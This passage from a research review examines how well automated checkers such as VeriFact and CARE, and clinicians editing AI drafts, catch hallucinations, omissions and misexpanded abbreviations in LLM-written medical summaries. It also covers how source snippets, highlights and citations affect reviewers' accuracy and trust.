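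Chung and colleagues conclude from this that VeriFact's agreement may fall from 88.8% towards 79% if a clinician edits an LLM's draft and adds things that are not yet in the record. The same problem arises with new patients whose earlier records have not arrived. A hospital could avoid some false alarms by running the check before the clinician edits the draft, but then nothing checks the clinician's additions.

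### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

An automated check is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the text. In the VeriFact preprint, Chung and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge the claims, with different instructions for each job. But a model that misreads an abbreviation when it writes a summary may well misread it again when it checks one.

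Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries written by four models. Two of these models also did the checking, with GPT-5 labelling the answer key and GPT-5-mini acting as the judge. After recalibration, CARE kept the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination below its 15% limit for all four models. On the conversations, it flagged 99.0% of the hallucinated sentences in GPT-5's summaries and 87.5% in Llama's.

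This seemingly good result comes from a test that could not have detected the most worrying kind of failure. If GPT-5 writes a false sentence and then labels it correct in the answer key, the test does not count it as an error, so it cannot show that the software missed it. CARE also flagged 62% of GPT-5's sentences on the conversations, and a check that flags that many will catch most errors even if it is poor at telling true sentences from false ones.

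Another test examined the labeller and the judge, which are both GPT-5 models. They deliberately removed some hallucination labels from the answer key, recalibrated CARE on the damaged key, and used the original key to count the summaries that then had an unflagged hallucination. In one version they removed labels at random, and in another they concentrated the removals on sentences that the judge rated as supported. The limit was 15% throughout.

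| Damage to the answer key | Conversations | Notes on a hospital stay | Chest X-rays | All notes from an admission | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Overlooks 20% at random | 14.7% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| Overlooks 50% at random | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Overlooks what the judge also misses | 17.3% | 16.2% | 11.8% | 27.1% | 6.6% |

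Random mistakes in the key do little harm until there are many of them, because a summary with one hallucination often has others, some of which the key still records. Mistakes shared by the key and the judge do more harm on the longest records, where the proportion of summaries with an unflagged hallucination more than doubled. Calibration cannot correct for errors that are missing from both the key and the judge's scores.

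The last row is a deliberately pessimistic case, but the real labels show some evidence of shared mistakes. Bedi and colleagues looked at 19 hallucinations that GPT-5 had missed in the conversation summaries. GPT-5-mini had given seven of them a perfect score of 1.00, so no threshold below 1.00 would have flagged them. Bedi and colleagues recommend calibrating on clinicians' labels where a hospital has them. Using a judge from a different company than the writer is an easier precaution, though models from different companies may still learn the same mistakes from similar training text.

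### Other kinds of document, and longer ones

Hospitals will be tempted to calibrate a check on one kind of document and use it on others. When Bedi and colleagues did this with CARE's omission thresholds, the average share of omissions missed stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other. CARE held up fairly well because the thresholds had been stricter than necessary, which left a wide safety margin. Bedi and colleagues did not repeat the test for hallucinations, where the margin is narrower.

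Length did matter for hallucinations. After calibration on the shorter half of the private hospital admissions, 17.5% of the longer ones had an unflagged hallucination, compared with 12.7% under a random split. Calibration on the longer half gave 8.5% for the shorter ones. This makes sense because a longer summary has more sentences in which an error can go unflagged. On the other four kinds of text, the share stayed below 15% whichever half was used for calibration. But a hospital that sets its thresholds on short, routine stays is likely to miss the most errors in the summaries of its most complicated patients.

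Software built for LLM prose also has trouble with clinicians' own notes. When Chung and colleagues split clinicians' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the results were list fragments, instructions or questions rather than statements that could be true or false. Having an LLM rewrite the text as simple claims reduced this to 0.4%, but it means a model rewords the text before anyone checks it.

### Judges that waver and rules that don't

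An LLM judge can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Chung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. VeriFact retrieved seven facts. A nurse had written that he took the Ambien instead of the methadone, while two physician entries attributed his mental state to infection. One physician thought his pain medicines might have complicated it.

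When the seven facts were ordered by relevance, with the Ambien entry at the top, VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported and cited the infection. When they were ordered by date, with the Ambien entry at the bottom, it labelled the claim Supported and cited the nurse's note, which records only what he took, not its effect on him. With the date ordering, review by exception would have hidden this doubtful explanation from the clinician. Over the whole dataset, the order of the facts made little difference to VeriFact's agreement rate, which is another reason not to rely on agreement rates to find this kind of error.

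Repetition can also mislead a judge. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* examines repetition across several papers on one trial, and copied notes can have the same effect. If VeriFact retrieves 50 facts and 20 of them are copies of one old entry, the judge may count them as 20 separate observations.

A fixed rule, such as a program that compares the dose in a summary with the dose in the medication table, gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can see exactly why it raised a flag. DOSSIER has these advantages only in part, because its database queries run like any other program but an LLM writes them.

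The drawback of rules is that they cover little. For the man with the bile duct infection, a rule could confirm the septic shock and the breathing tube, but it would pass the false link between them that VeriFact's judge caught. Rules work well for doses, dates and laboratory results, where a wrong value can do serious harm and the right one is recorded in a table. For claims about causes, or about what a clinician was thinking, a hospital has to choose between an LLM judge and a person.

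### What it would take to know r

A hospital that wants to hide unflagged text from its clinicians needs to measure r for its own documents and software. To estimate a recall of about 0.88 to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 160 known errors. If 5% of statements are wrong, clinicians would have to label about 3,200 statements, including all the unflagged ones, to find that many errors. This would take one person about 130 hours at the pace of VeriFact's labellers, or about 450 hours at the 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found.

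One labeller is probably not enough, because clinicians often disagree about whether a claim is unsupported, and using three would triple the hours. The hospital would then have an average r for the documents it sampled. It would need a separate sample to find out whether r is lower for long admissions, and a new sample whenever the vendor replaces the model that writes the drafts or the model that checks them.

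## Do clinicians catch the errors that the checks miss?

Clinicians correct some errors in AI drafts and leave many others, and the share they correct depends heavily on the kind of error. In one emergency department, doctors removed about four in five of the unsupported statements a model had added, but corrected only about one in four of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. These are catch rates for ordinary reading, not values of cu, the catch rate for errors that a check has already missed. Researchers seldom measure cu, and the most detailed attempt involved only three clinicians.

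### Editing a draft is not the same as catching its errors

Suppose a draft contains two errors and software flags one of them. A doctor shortens three sentences and fixes the flagged error. She has caught half of the errors, but her cu for that draft is zero because she missed the unflagged one. A researcher who recorded only her edits would conclude that she had reviewed the draft diligently.

Much of the research on AI-drafted replies to patients is about how clinicians edit them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Researchers often measured edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the message sent. This doesn't measure an edit's clinical importance, since correcting a dose may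 change fewer characters than making a greeting friendlier.

Reading time is another indirect measure. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies by primary care physicians, some of whom had drafts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the examples given, they kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. This suggests they were paying attention, but nobody had listed the errors in the drafts, so we don't know what share the physicians caught.

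A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, but low use of drafts may not be a sign of vigilance. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so clinicians didn't necessarily read and reject the drafts they left unused.

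*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation at a Dutch academic hospital, deliberately excluded physician editing because physicians' differing styles would have obscured the model's own strengths and weaknesses. That is a sensible way to judge a model, but it does not test how well physicians review its output.

### Whether editing improves the text

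In a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors' edits greatly improved poor AI drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised 21 eye doctors, of whom 17 took part. Eight edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and nine wrote from scratch, all for the same six simulated patients. Specialists who did not know how each document was written rated it from 0 to 10.

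| Document | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The doctors' edits clearly improved the drafts. It is less clear that the doctors caught errors, because the ratings also covered style and concision, and Takayama and colleagues note that text from rigid templates often needs changes to suit a doctor's preferences. Only one specialist rated each case. Editing a referral took about 53 seconds longer than writing one from scratch, and editing a summary took about 59 seconds less than writing one, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

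A Korean study found almost the opposite. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3 8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on medical text and discharge notes from their own hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

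Physicians' edits raised the drafts' average conciseness score from 3.98 to 4.23, but completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23 and correctness from 4.45 to 4.38. The physicians seem to have cut useful material along with the padding. The fall in correctness may not be real, because the raters agreed poorly on correctness. It was also no longer significant when the analysis used only each rater's first 50 cases, so that no rater saw the same draft repeatedly.

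The two results are compatible if editing helps most when the draft is bad. The Seoul drafts already scored higher than the physicians' handwritten notes for completeness and correctness, so the physicians had fewer errors to fix and more good content that their edits could damage. They also worked fast, taking a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand.

The drafts strongly influenced what the Seoul physicians finally wrote. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves an hour earlier. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were about as close to his or her own version as to the draft. For the other five, an item missing from the draft had a good chance of staying out of the final note, even if the physician would have included it when writing alone.

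Errors can survive editing even when the edited text seems as good overall as a human's. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by an LLM and some by physicians. They made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's summaries. Senior physicians judged the edited versions equal in overall quality, but they thought the LLM's contained more false statements, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of these errors were minor, and the senior physicians attributed many of them to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

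### Known errors, counted one by one

Measuring a catch rate requires listing the errors in the drafts and comparing them with the final text. The Seoul team did this on a small scale. They found seven errors in the 50 drafts, six omissions and one invention. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that staff had not applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

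That is a catch rate of 83%, but for a single error. Even if the six physicians are typical, five out of six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The error was also fairly easy to catch, because the physicians had written their own notes on the same patient not long before, and whether a patient has a splint is a simple physical fact.

Song and colleagues did not report how many of the omissions in the drafts the physicians repaired. They did find that 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for the six cases (58%) left out the same item as the draft, which they take as a sign that the items were not very important. It could equally mean that physicians and models miss the same things, in which case a physician editing a draft would tend to miss the omission too. If physicians add only what they would have written anyway, they would repair at most about 42% of such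 omissions.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint released in October 2026, reports a trial that counted more errors. Researchers in a paediatric emergency department randomised 153 children to discharge documents that were either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an LLM. The LLM was an unnamed open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

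Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) before signing them. That looks like thorough review, but the error counts are mixed:

- The model added 22 statements that the record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%).
- It expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected six of them (27%).

With 22 errors of each kind, the true catch rates could be roughly 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. These ranges are rough because several errors may have come from the same draft or been reviewed by the same doctor. Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A combined rate of 55% would hide it and would also change with the mix of errors. If a model made things up less often but misread just as many abbreviations, the combined rate would fall even if reviewers were as good as before at catching each kind of error.

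Some of the doctors may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it didn't matter. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the physicians' final records, with or without AI. That is reassuring about these particular errors, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Why a wrong abbreviation survives

An unsupported addition is visible in the text. The doctor who treated the child remembers the visit, so she can spot a sentence about something that did not happen and delete it without opening the record.

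When a model expands an abbreviation wrongly, the error starts from something in the record. Suppose a nurse writes "BS normal" after examining a child with stomach pain. She means bowel sounds, but the model writes "blood sugar normal". The sentence reads well, and a normal blood sugar would be unremarkable in this child. The abbreviation no longer appears in the text, so the doctor can discover the mistake only by going back to the nurse's entry or remembering that nobody measured the child's blood sugar. Even a careful reader has little reason to do either.

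Given the claim "blood sugar was normal" and the snippet "BS normal", an LLM judge could well misread "BS" too and label the claim Supported, so both r and cu may be low for errors like this. If a hospital measured cu on invented statements and applied it to the errors its software misses, its estimate would be too optimistic.

Software could deal with much of the problem by following a fixed rule: leave abbreviations as they are, or show the original letters beside each expansion. Readers would then have the clue they need, without an LLM having to judge whether the expansion is right.

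Misheard speech causes a similar difficulty at an earlier stage. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) used Google's NotebookLM to transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors. They did this in May and June 2025, when NotebookLM ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, a consultation had about 2,200 words, and its transcript changed the meaning of about 19 words or phrases. Medical terms made up 15% of the wrong words but 42% of the errors that changed the meaning. The misheard terms included the common drugs atorvastatin and lisinopril. Telling the model what vocabulary to expect did not help.

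A check that compares a scribe's note with such a transcript would find support for the wrong word. Its r for these errors is essentially zero unless it also uses another source, such as the medication list. Without one, catching the errors depends entirely on the clinician's memory of the conversation. Nolan and Burke did not have clinicians review notes based on the transcripts, and many of the 19 errors might never reach a note. But a wrong drug name in a plausible sentence is more like the paediatric department's abbreviations than like an imaginary splint.

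### Three clinicians and the CARE flags

Unlike these studies, a preliminary test by Bedi and colleagues had reviewers work with flags from CARE, the team's software for marking likely hallucinations and omissions. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents in March and April 2026. The documents were doctor–patient conversations or notes on a hospital stay, each with a summary by an LLM. The LLM was presumably Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the summaries in most of the team's experiments.

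Clinicians reviewed documents with or without CARE's flags, assigned at random (37 reviews with flags, 38 without). Either way, they read the whole source and the whole summary, highlighted any source sentence they thought was important and missing from the summary, and then edited the summary. GPT-5's labels served as the answer key. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE than the one used for the paper's main results, so the published recall does not apply to this test.

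In the main result, "coverage" of omissions rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them. For reviews without flags, coverage is the share of real omissions that the clinician highlighted. For reviews with flags, it also includes every real omission that CARE displayed, whether or not the clinician reacted to it. Some increase was therefore almost guaranteed, and software that displayed the entire source would score 100% even if the clinician did nothing.

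The published breakdown makes it possible to separate the reader's contribution from the software's:

| Share of real omissions, in reviews with flags | |
|---|---|
| Flagged and highlighted by the clinician | 38.0% |
| Flagged but not highlighted | 18.7% |
| Not flagged, highlighted by the clinician | 22.3% |
| Neither flagged nor highlighted | 21.0% |

With flags, clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions (the first and third rows combined). That is 9.9 points more than without flags, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other 18.7 points of the increase are flagged omissions that the clinician did not highlight. Some clinicians may have noticed these but thought it unnecessary to highlight a sentence that already had a coloured mark.

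Even the 9.9-point gain may overstate how much the flags helped clinicians. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review with or without flags, and 15.2% of those were in GPT-5's key in both cases, so they found about five real omissions per review either way. The share of omissions they found could still have risen if the documents with flags had fewer to find, and these documents did include relatively more of the short conversations. The averages don't combine exactly, so this is a reason to be cautious about the gain, not proof that it was zero.

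The flags did not visibly improve the summaries, whatever the clinicians noticed. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited versions, and by its labels, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. GPT-5 makes mistakes, and no clinician scored the final texts, but this result is the closest to what patients would care about.

Results also varied more from reader to reader than they did with and without flags. Without flags, the readers highlighted 70%, 63% and 20% of the real omissions, and with flags they highlighted 71%, 76% and 33%. The clinician who highlighted 20% without flags had a coverage score of 68% with CARE, roughly half of it from sentences that the clinician had not highlighted. A hospital that measured only the group's average would know little about any one reviewer. The low scorer may simply have disagreed with GPT-5 about what was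 important enough to include.

### Hallucinations, flagged and unflagged

The results for hallucinations are closer to cf and cu, because Bedi and colleagues checked whether clinicians had removed or rewritten each unsupported sentence. Clinicians changed 47% of these sentences in reviews without flags and 56% in reviews with flags. In the reviews with flags, they changed 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had caused the overall increase, clinicians should have changed a higher share of the flagged sentences than of the unflagged ones.

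These percentages must be based on few sentences. At the two datasets' hallucination rates, 37 summaries would contain about 40 unsupported sentences. If the overall 56% is the pooled result for flagged and unflagged sentences, the flagged ones made up about 14% to 43% of the total, or about six to 17 sentences. One or two different decisions could therefore change which of the two rates, 51% or 58%, is higher.

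It would also mean that this early version of CARE missed more than half of the hallucinations. The later version flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians identified, and reviewers might respond differently to more accurate flags.

Changing a sentence also doesn't prove that the clinician saw what was wrong with it. One of the three clinicians reported rewriting most summaries from scratch. Rewriting from scratch changes flagged errors, unflagged errors and correct sentences at much the same rate. To interpret the 51% and 58%, we would need to know how often the clinicians changed correct sentences. If they changed half of those too, the figures would reflect how much the clinicians rewrite more than how well they find errors.

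### The catch rates side by side

The table lists the results that count errors. The two omission rates for reviews with flags are approximate because they were calculated for this report by dividing the paper's averages (38.0 by 56.7, and 22.3 by 43.3).

| Study and model that wrote the text | Kind of error | Flag on the error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil: unnamed open-weight model | Unsupported addition | No flags reported | 18 of 22 removed (82%) |
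| Yesil: same model | Wrongly expanded abbreviation | No flags reported | 6 of 22 corrected (27%) |
| Song and colleagues: adapted Llama 3 8B (2024) | One invented procedure | No flags in use | Removed from 5 of 6 notes (83%) |
| Bedi and colleagues: probably Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Hallucinated sentence | No flags in use | 47% changed |
| Same | Hallucinated sentence | Yes | 51% changed |
| Same | Hallucinated sentence | No, but flags elsewhere | 58% changed |
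| Same | Omission | No flags in use | 50% highlighted |
| Same | Omission | Yes | About 67% highlighted |
| Same | Omission | No, but flags elsewhere | About 52% highlighted |

Only two of the nine rows concern errors that a check had not flagged, and both rely on the same three co-authors. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because removing a false statement corrects the record, while highlighting a missing statement is only a first step towards adding it.

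Of the doctors in the table, only those in the paediatric trial worked on documents that went to current patients. The CARE reviewers had benchmark documents about strangers, so they could not draw on any memory of the patient, which is the main advantage that defenders of full review claim for the treating doctor. But they took over 11 minutes per review and were instructed to look for missing content. A hospitalist at the end of a shift remembers the patient better but has less time. These results don't show which difference matters more.

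### Do flags draw attention away from the rest?

In the CARE test, reviewers who were shown flags found errors in unflagged text at least as often as people reading without any flags found errors overall. They highlighted about 52% of the unflagged omissions, compared with 50% of all omissions when no flags were in use. For hallucinations, the figures were 58% and 47%. If automation bias had made reviewers neglect unflagged text, they should have found a smaller share of its errors than people reading without flags.

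This is weak evidence against the concern that flags make clinicians read less attentively. The published interval for omissions that clinicians found beyond the flags is 15% to 30% of the total, which would mean they caught between about 35% and 70% of unflagged omissions. That range is too wide to rule out a moderate fall in attention. The comparison also assumes that the omissions CARE missed were about as hard for a person to spot as the others. If they were easier, for example because CARE missed a kind of omission that is obvious to a clinician, attention could have fallen without lowering the rate.

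The conditions also gave the clinicians little reason to become complacent. As co-authors of the paper, they may have known that CARE misses things. Each saw flags on only about a dozen documents, which is hardly enough to form a habit of relying on them. CARE displayed about 25 source sentences per review, and fewer than one in five was a real omission according to the key. With so many false alarms, the clinicians were unlikely to assume that the software caught every omission. In the survey afterwards, they rated their trust in the annotations at 3.8 out of 5, which is favourable but short of full trust.

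Reviewers with a more accurate check would have better reason to skim the unflagged text than these three did. Finding out whether they skim it would take a longer study with such software.

### What the measured rates do to the comparison

The earlier comparison used invented catch rates: 80% for flagged errors, 30% for unflagged errors and 50% for a clinician without software. Estimates based on the CARE test would be 51%, 58% and 47%. With the same batch of 1,000 statements, 50 errors and a recall of 0.88, the results change as follows.

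| Arrangement | Errors that escape, invented rates | Errors that escape, CARE test rates |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads everything, no check | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Clinician reads only the flags | 14.8 | 27.6 |
| Clinician reads everything, with flags | 13.0 | 24.1 |

The large advantage of review by exception has disappeared, because it depended mostly on the assumption that clinicians would usually fix flagged errors. If they fix only half of them, the software's high recall does little good.

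The new figures are not a forecast, because cf could be well above 51% in review by exception. The CARE reviewers had to read a whole summary and its source, and someone who receives only six flagged sentences might examine each one more closely. Review by exception catches a share r × cf of the errors, so it beats a clinician reading alone only if r × cf is greater than that clinician's own catch rate. With a recall of 0.88 and an unaided rate of 47%, cf must exceed 53%.

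The answer also depends on the kind of error. The paediatric doctors removed 82% of unsupported additions without any help. To beat them at a recall of 0.88, reviewers who saw only the flags would have to correct more than 93% of the flagged additions, so hiding unflagged text from such doctors could easily leave more additions in place. The doctors caught only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations, so at the same recall reviewers would need to correct only about 31% of the flagged ones to match them. But that recall is doubtful for abbreviations. If the software flagged fewer than 27% of them, reviewers who corrected every flagged error would still catch fewer than the doctors who read everything.

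## Do snippets make reviewers more accurate, or only faster and more confident?

Snippets have made readers much more accurate in some experiments and more likely to accept wrong answers in others. In one, links to the source raised readers' accuracy on faulty AI summaries from 12.5% to 70%. In another, highlights made readers faster but lowered their accuracy on wrong answers from 72% to 55%. Most of these readers were patients, students or paid online workers, so the results suggest how clinicians might behave but don't measure how often clinicians catch errors.

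Results for correct and incorrect AI output should be analyzed separately, because a display that only makes people more trusting will raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Since AI output is mostly right, average accuracy can go up even though more errors get through.

### Links from a summary to a medical note

The strongest evidence for snippets comes from Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*. They used GPT-4 to summarise clinicians' visit notes and link each phrase of the summary to the matching words in the note. The summary and note appeared side by side, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted its source.

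Twenty readers completed the study. Most of those recruited came from a council of patients and families, and the median age was 60. Each reader answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained hallucinations, half of them with links. The hallucinations were real GPT-4 errors, which the researchers had selected rather than planted. In one case, the summary mentioned tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the link led to an entry that only called her hypertension stable.

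When the summary was wrong, readers answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with links and five of 40 without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. On summaries that experts had verified as correct, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The readers were about equally confident with and without links, even on the faulty summaries, where they got only one question in eight right without links. A hospital therefore can't use reviewers' reported confidence to judge whether snippets work.

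Doctors would probably gain less than these readers did. A typical note had about 300 words, which a doctor could read in little more than a minute and would understand better than most patients. But a hospital record can be hundreds of times longer, so a link would save much more searching.

### Highlights on the facts behind an answer

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which an LLM highlights the key facts in a question and marks where its answer uses them. The highlights link the answer to the question, not to an outside source, but like snippets, they give readers the impression that the answer rests on something they can check.

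The readers were 63 students who judged whether answers to maths problems and reading questions were correct. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them. Half the answers were wrong, and readers had at most two minutes for each. The models, which included GPT-4o, date from 2024.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
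| Accuracy when the answer was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights seem to have made readers more willing to accept any answer. Readers accepted 28% of the wrong answers without highlights and 45% with them. Across equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because LLMs are usually right. On their figures, this would be true whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would raise overall accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0% while also raising the number of wrong answers that readers accept from about 14 to 23. Clinical review is meant to find those 50 errors, so the higher average would be misleading.

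### Passages, explanations and arguments on both sides

An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared several kinds of evidence directly. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false.

One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten retrieved paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. A third saw an explanation that labeled the claim true or false, generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. A fourth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing for the claim and the other against it. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

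The table splits the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right verdict, which it did 78% of the time. The same split is used for every group, including those that never saw this explanation.

| What readers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
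| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. When the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who saw no evidence (last column).

Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. Readers who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. Readers who saw only the passages did better in those cases, though the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. VeriFact attaches a model-written reason to each label, and this result suggests that also showing the source may not cancel out a bad reason.

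People who read the passages were more confident than people who read explanations, even in their wrong judgments. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and readers were less accurate on those claims.

In this experiment, showing arguments for and against each claim came closest to showing contradicting evidence. Compared with a single explanation, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. Since GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, overall accuracy works out to about 69%, lower than with either passages or a single explanation.

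One reason is that an LLM can support a false claim with invented facts. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he actually ranked fifth. When asked to support it, GPT-3.5 stated that he ranked third. Readers often chose whichever argument seemed stronger, which is a poor method when a model has written both.

A contradicting snippet from a patient's record differs from an opposing argument written by an LLM, because software can show the snippet only if the record contains it. A note that says "Stop metformin" is evidence against a claim that the patient takes metformin, but an LLM may argue against the claim only because someone asked it to. The results therefore don't show that contradicting snippets would lower accuracy on true claims, but they are a good reason not to ask an LLM to invent an opposing case for every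 claim.

### Evidence spread across many documents

A clinician may need to compare a summary with dozens of notes. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the arrangement of the sources matters. Its 18 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, checked summaries that each covered 60 news articles. They used three layouts: a plain list, a map that placed articles by the parts of the summary they related to, and a map that grouped articles by topic.

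All three layouts included highlighted evidence and an LLM's label for each claim, so the study tested only how this information was arranged. Participants averaged 6.3 of ten tasks right with the list and 8.6 with either map. The map based on the summary was also the fastest, at 8.2 minutes for the ten tasks versus 12.3 with the list.

The gains were mostly in finding relevant articles and seeing which topics the collection covered. The layout made much less difference to whether people found contradicted or unsupported claims. On the contradiction task, three more of the 18 participants succeeded with the topic map than with the list, but the three layouts did not differ significantly overall. When participants had to pick the articles behind a sentence's label, the summary-based map made them more confident but not measurably more accurate.

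The maps may therefore be more useful for finding omissions than hallucinations. In a worked example by Xu and colleagues, the topic map showed a group of 26 articles that the summary had largely ignored. A similar map could reveal that a discharge summary leaves out a problem discussed in many notes, but it would be less likely to reveal one missing allergy. The study also doesn't report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect LLM labels, so it's unclear whether the highlighted evidence helped people notice an incorrect label.

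### What doctors do with source references

The experiments with doctors are less informative about errors. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For half of the patients, the physicians had an LLM's summary as well as the record. References at the end of the summary gave the type and date of each source note.

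Physicians averaged 86.7% accuracy and 9.5 minutes with the summary, and 88.1% and 10.3 minutes without it. Neither difference was significant. Physicians who used the summary for more questions finished sooner, but this may be because the summary covered the easier questions well.

When the summary was available, physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, without going back to the record. Their accuracy didn't suffer, presumably because the summaries were mostly right. The researchers did not plant errors or compare summaries with and without references, so the study can't show whether the references helped anyone catch a mistake. The physicians liked having the references, but some asked to see the source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling to the end.

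Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a tool close to what those physicians wanted. Clicking a sentence in a summary opens the original note, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. In late 2023 and early 2024, 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians tried it on invented patients. They gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100 and said it made the summary easier to check and trust.

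This shows that participants liked the design, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped them find errors or compare it with another display. Greater trust could be a benefit or a risk, depending on whether the summary was right. One author works at Abstractive Health, a company in this field.

Experiments on medical images show why the missing test matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), where all the AI advice was correct, physicians were most accurate when it came with marks on the image. Those who did not specialise in reading X-rays gained the most. *Do as AI say* (2021) also tested inaccurate advice, which physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject. Explanations may not help with this. In a 2024 study of hiring decisions, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect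 AI advice in a personnel selection task*, explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

The CARE test by Bedi and colleagues involved clinicians and real model errors, but it compared reviews with and without flags, not snippets. So no study seems to have measured how accurately doctors judge wrong clinical text with and without source snippets, the result a hospital would most want to know.

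### How often people check a citation

Readers can use a citation to find an error only if they look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, any questions they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant web links, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

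Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. This took almost no effort, but they did it for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked any.

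Participants who checked the sources trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed problems, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Either way, most of the extra trust can't have come from reading the sources.

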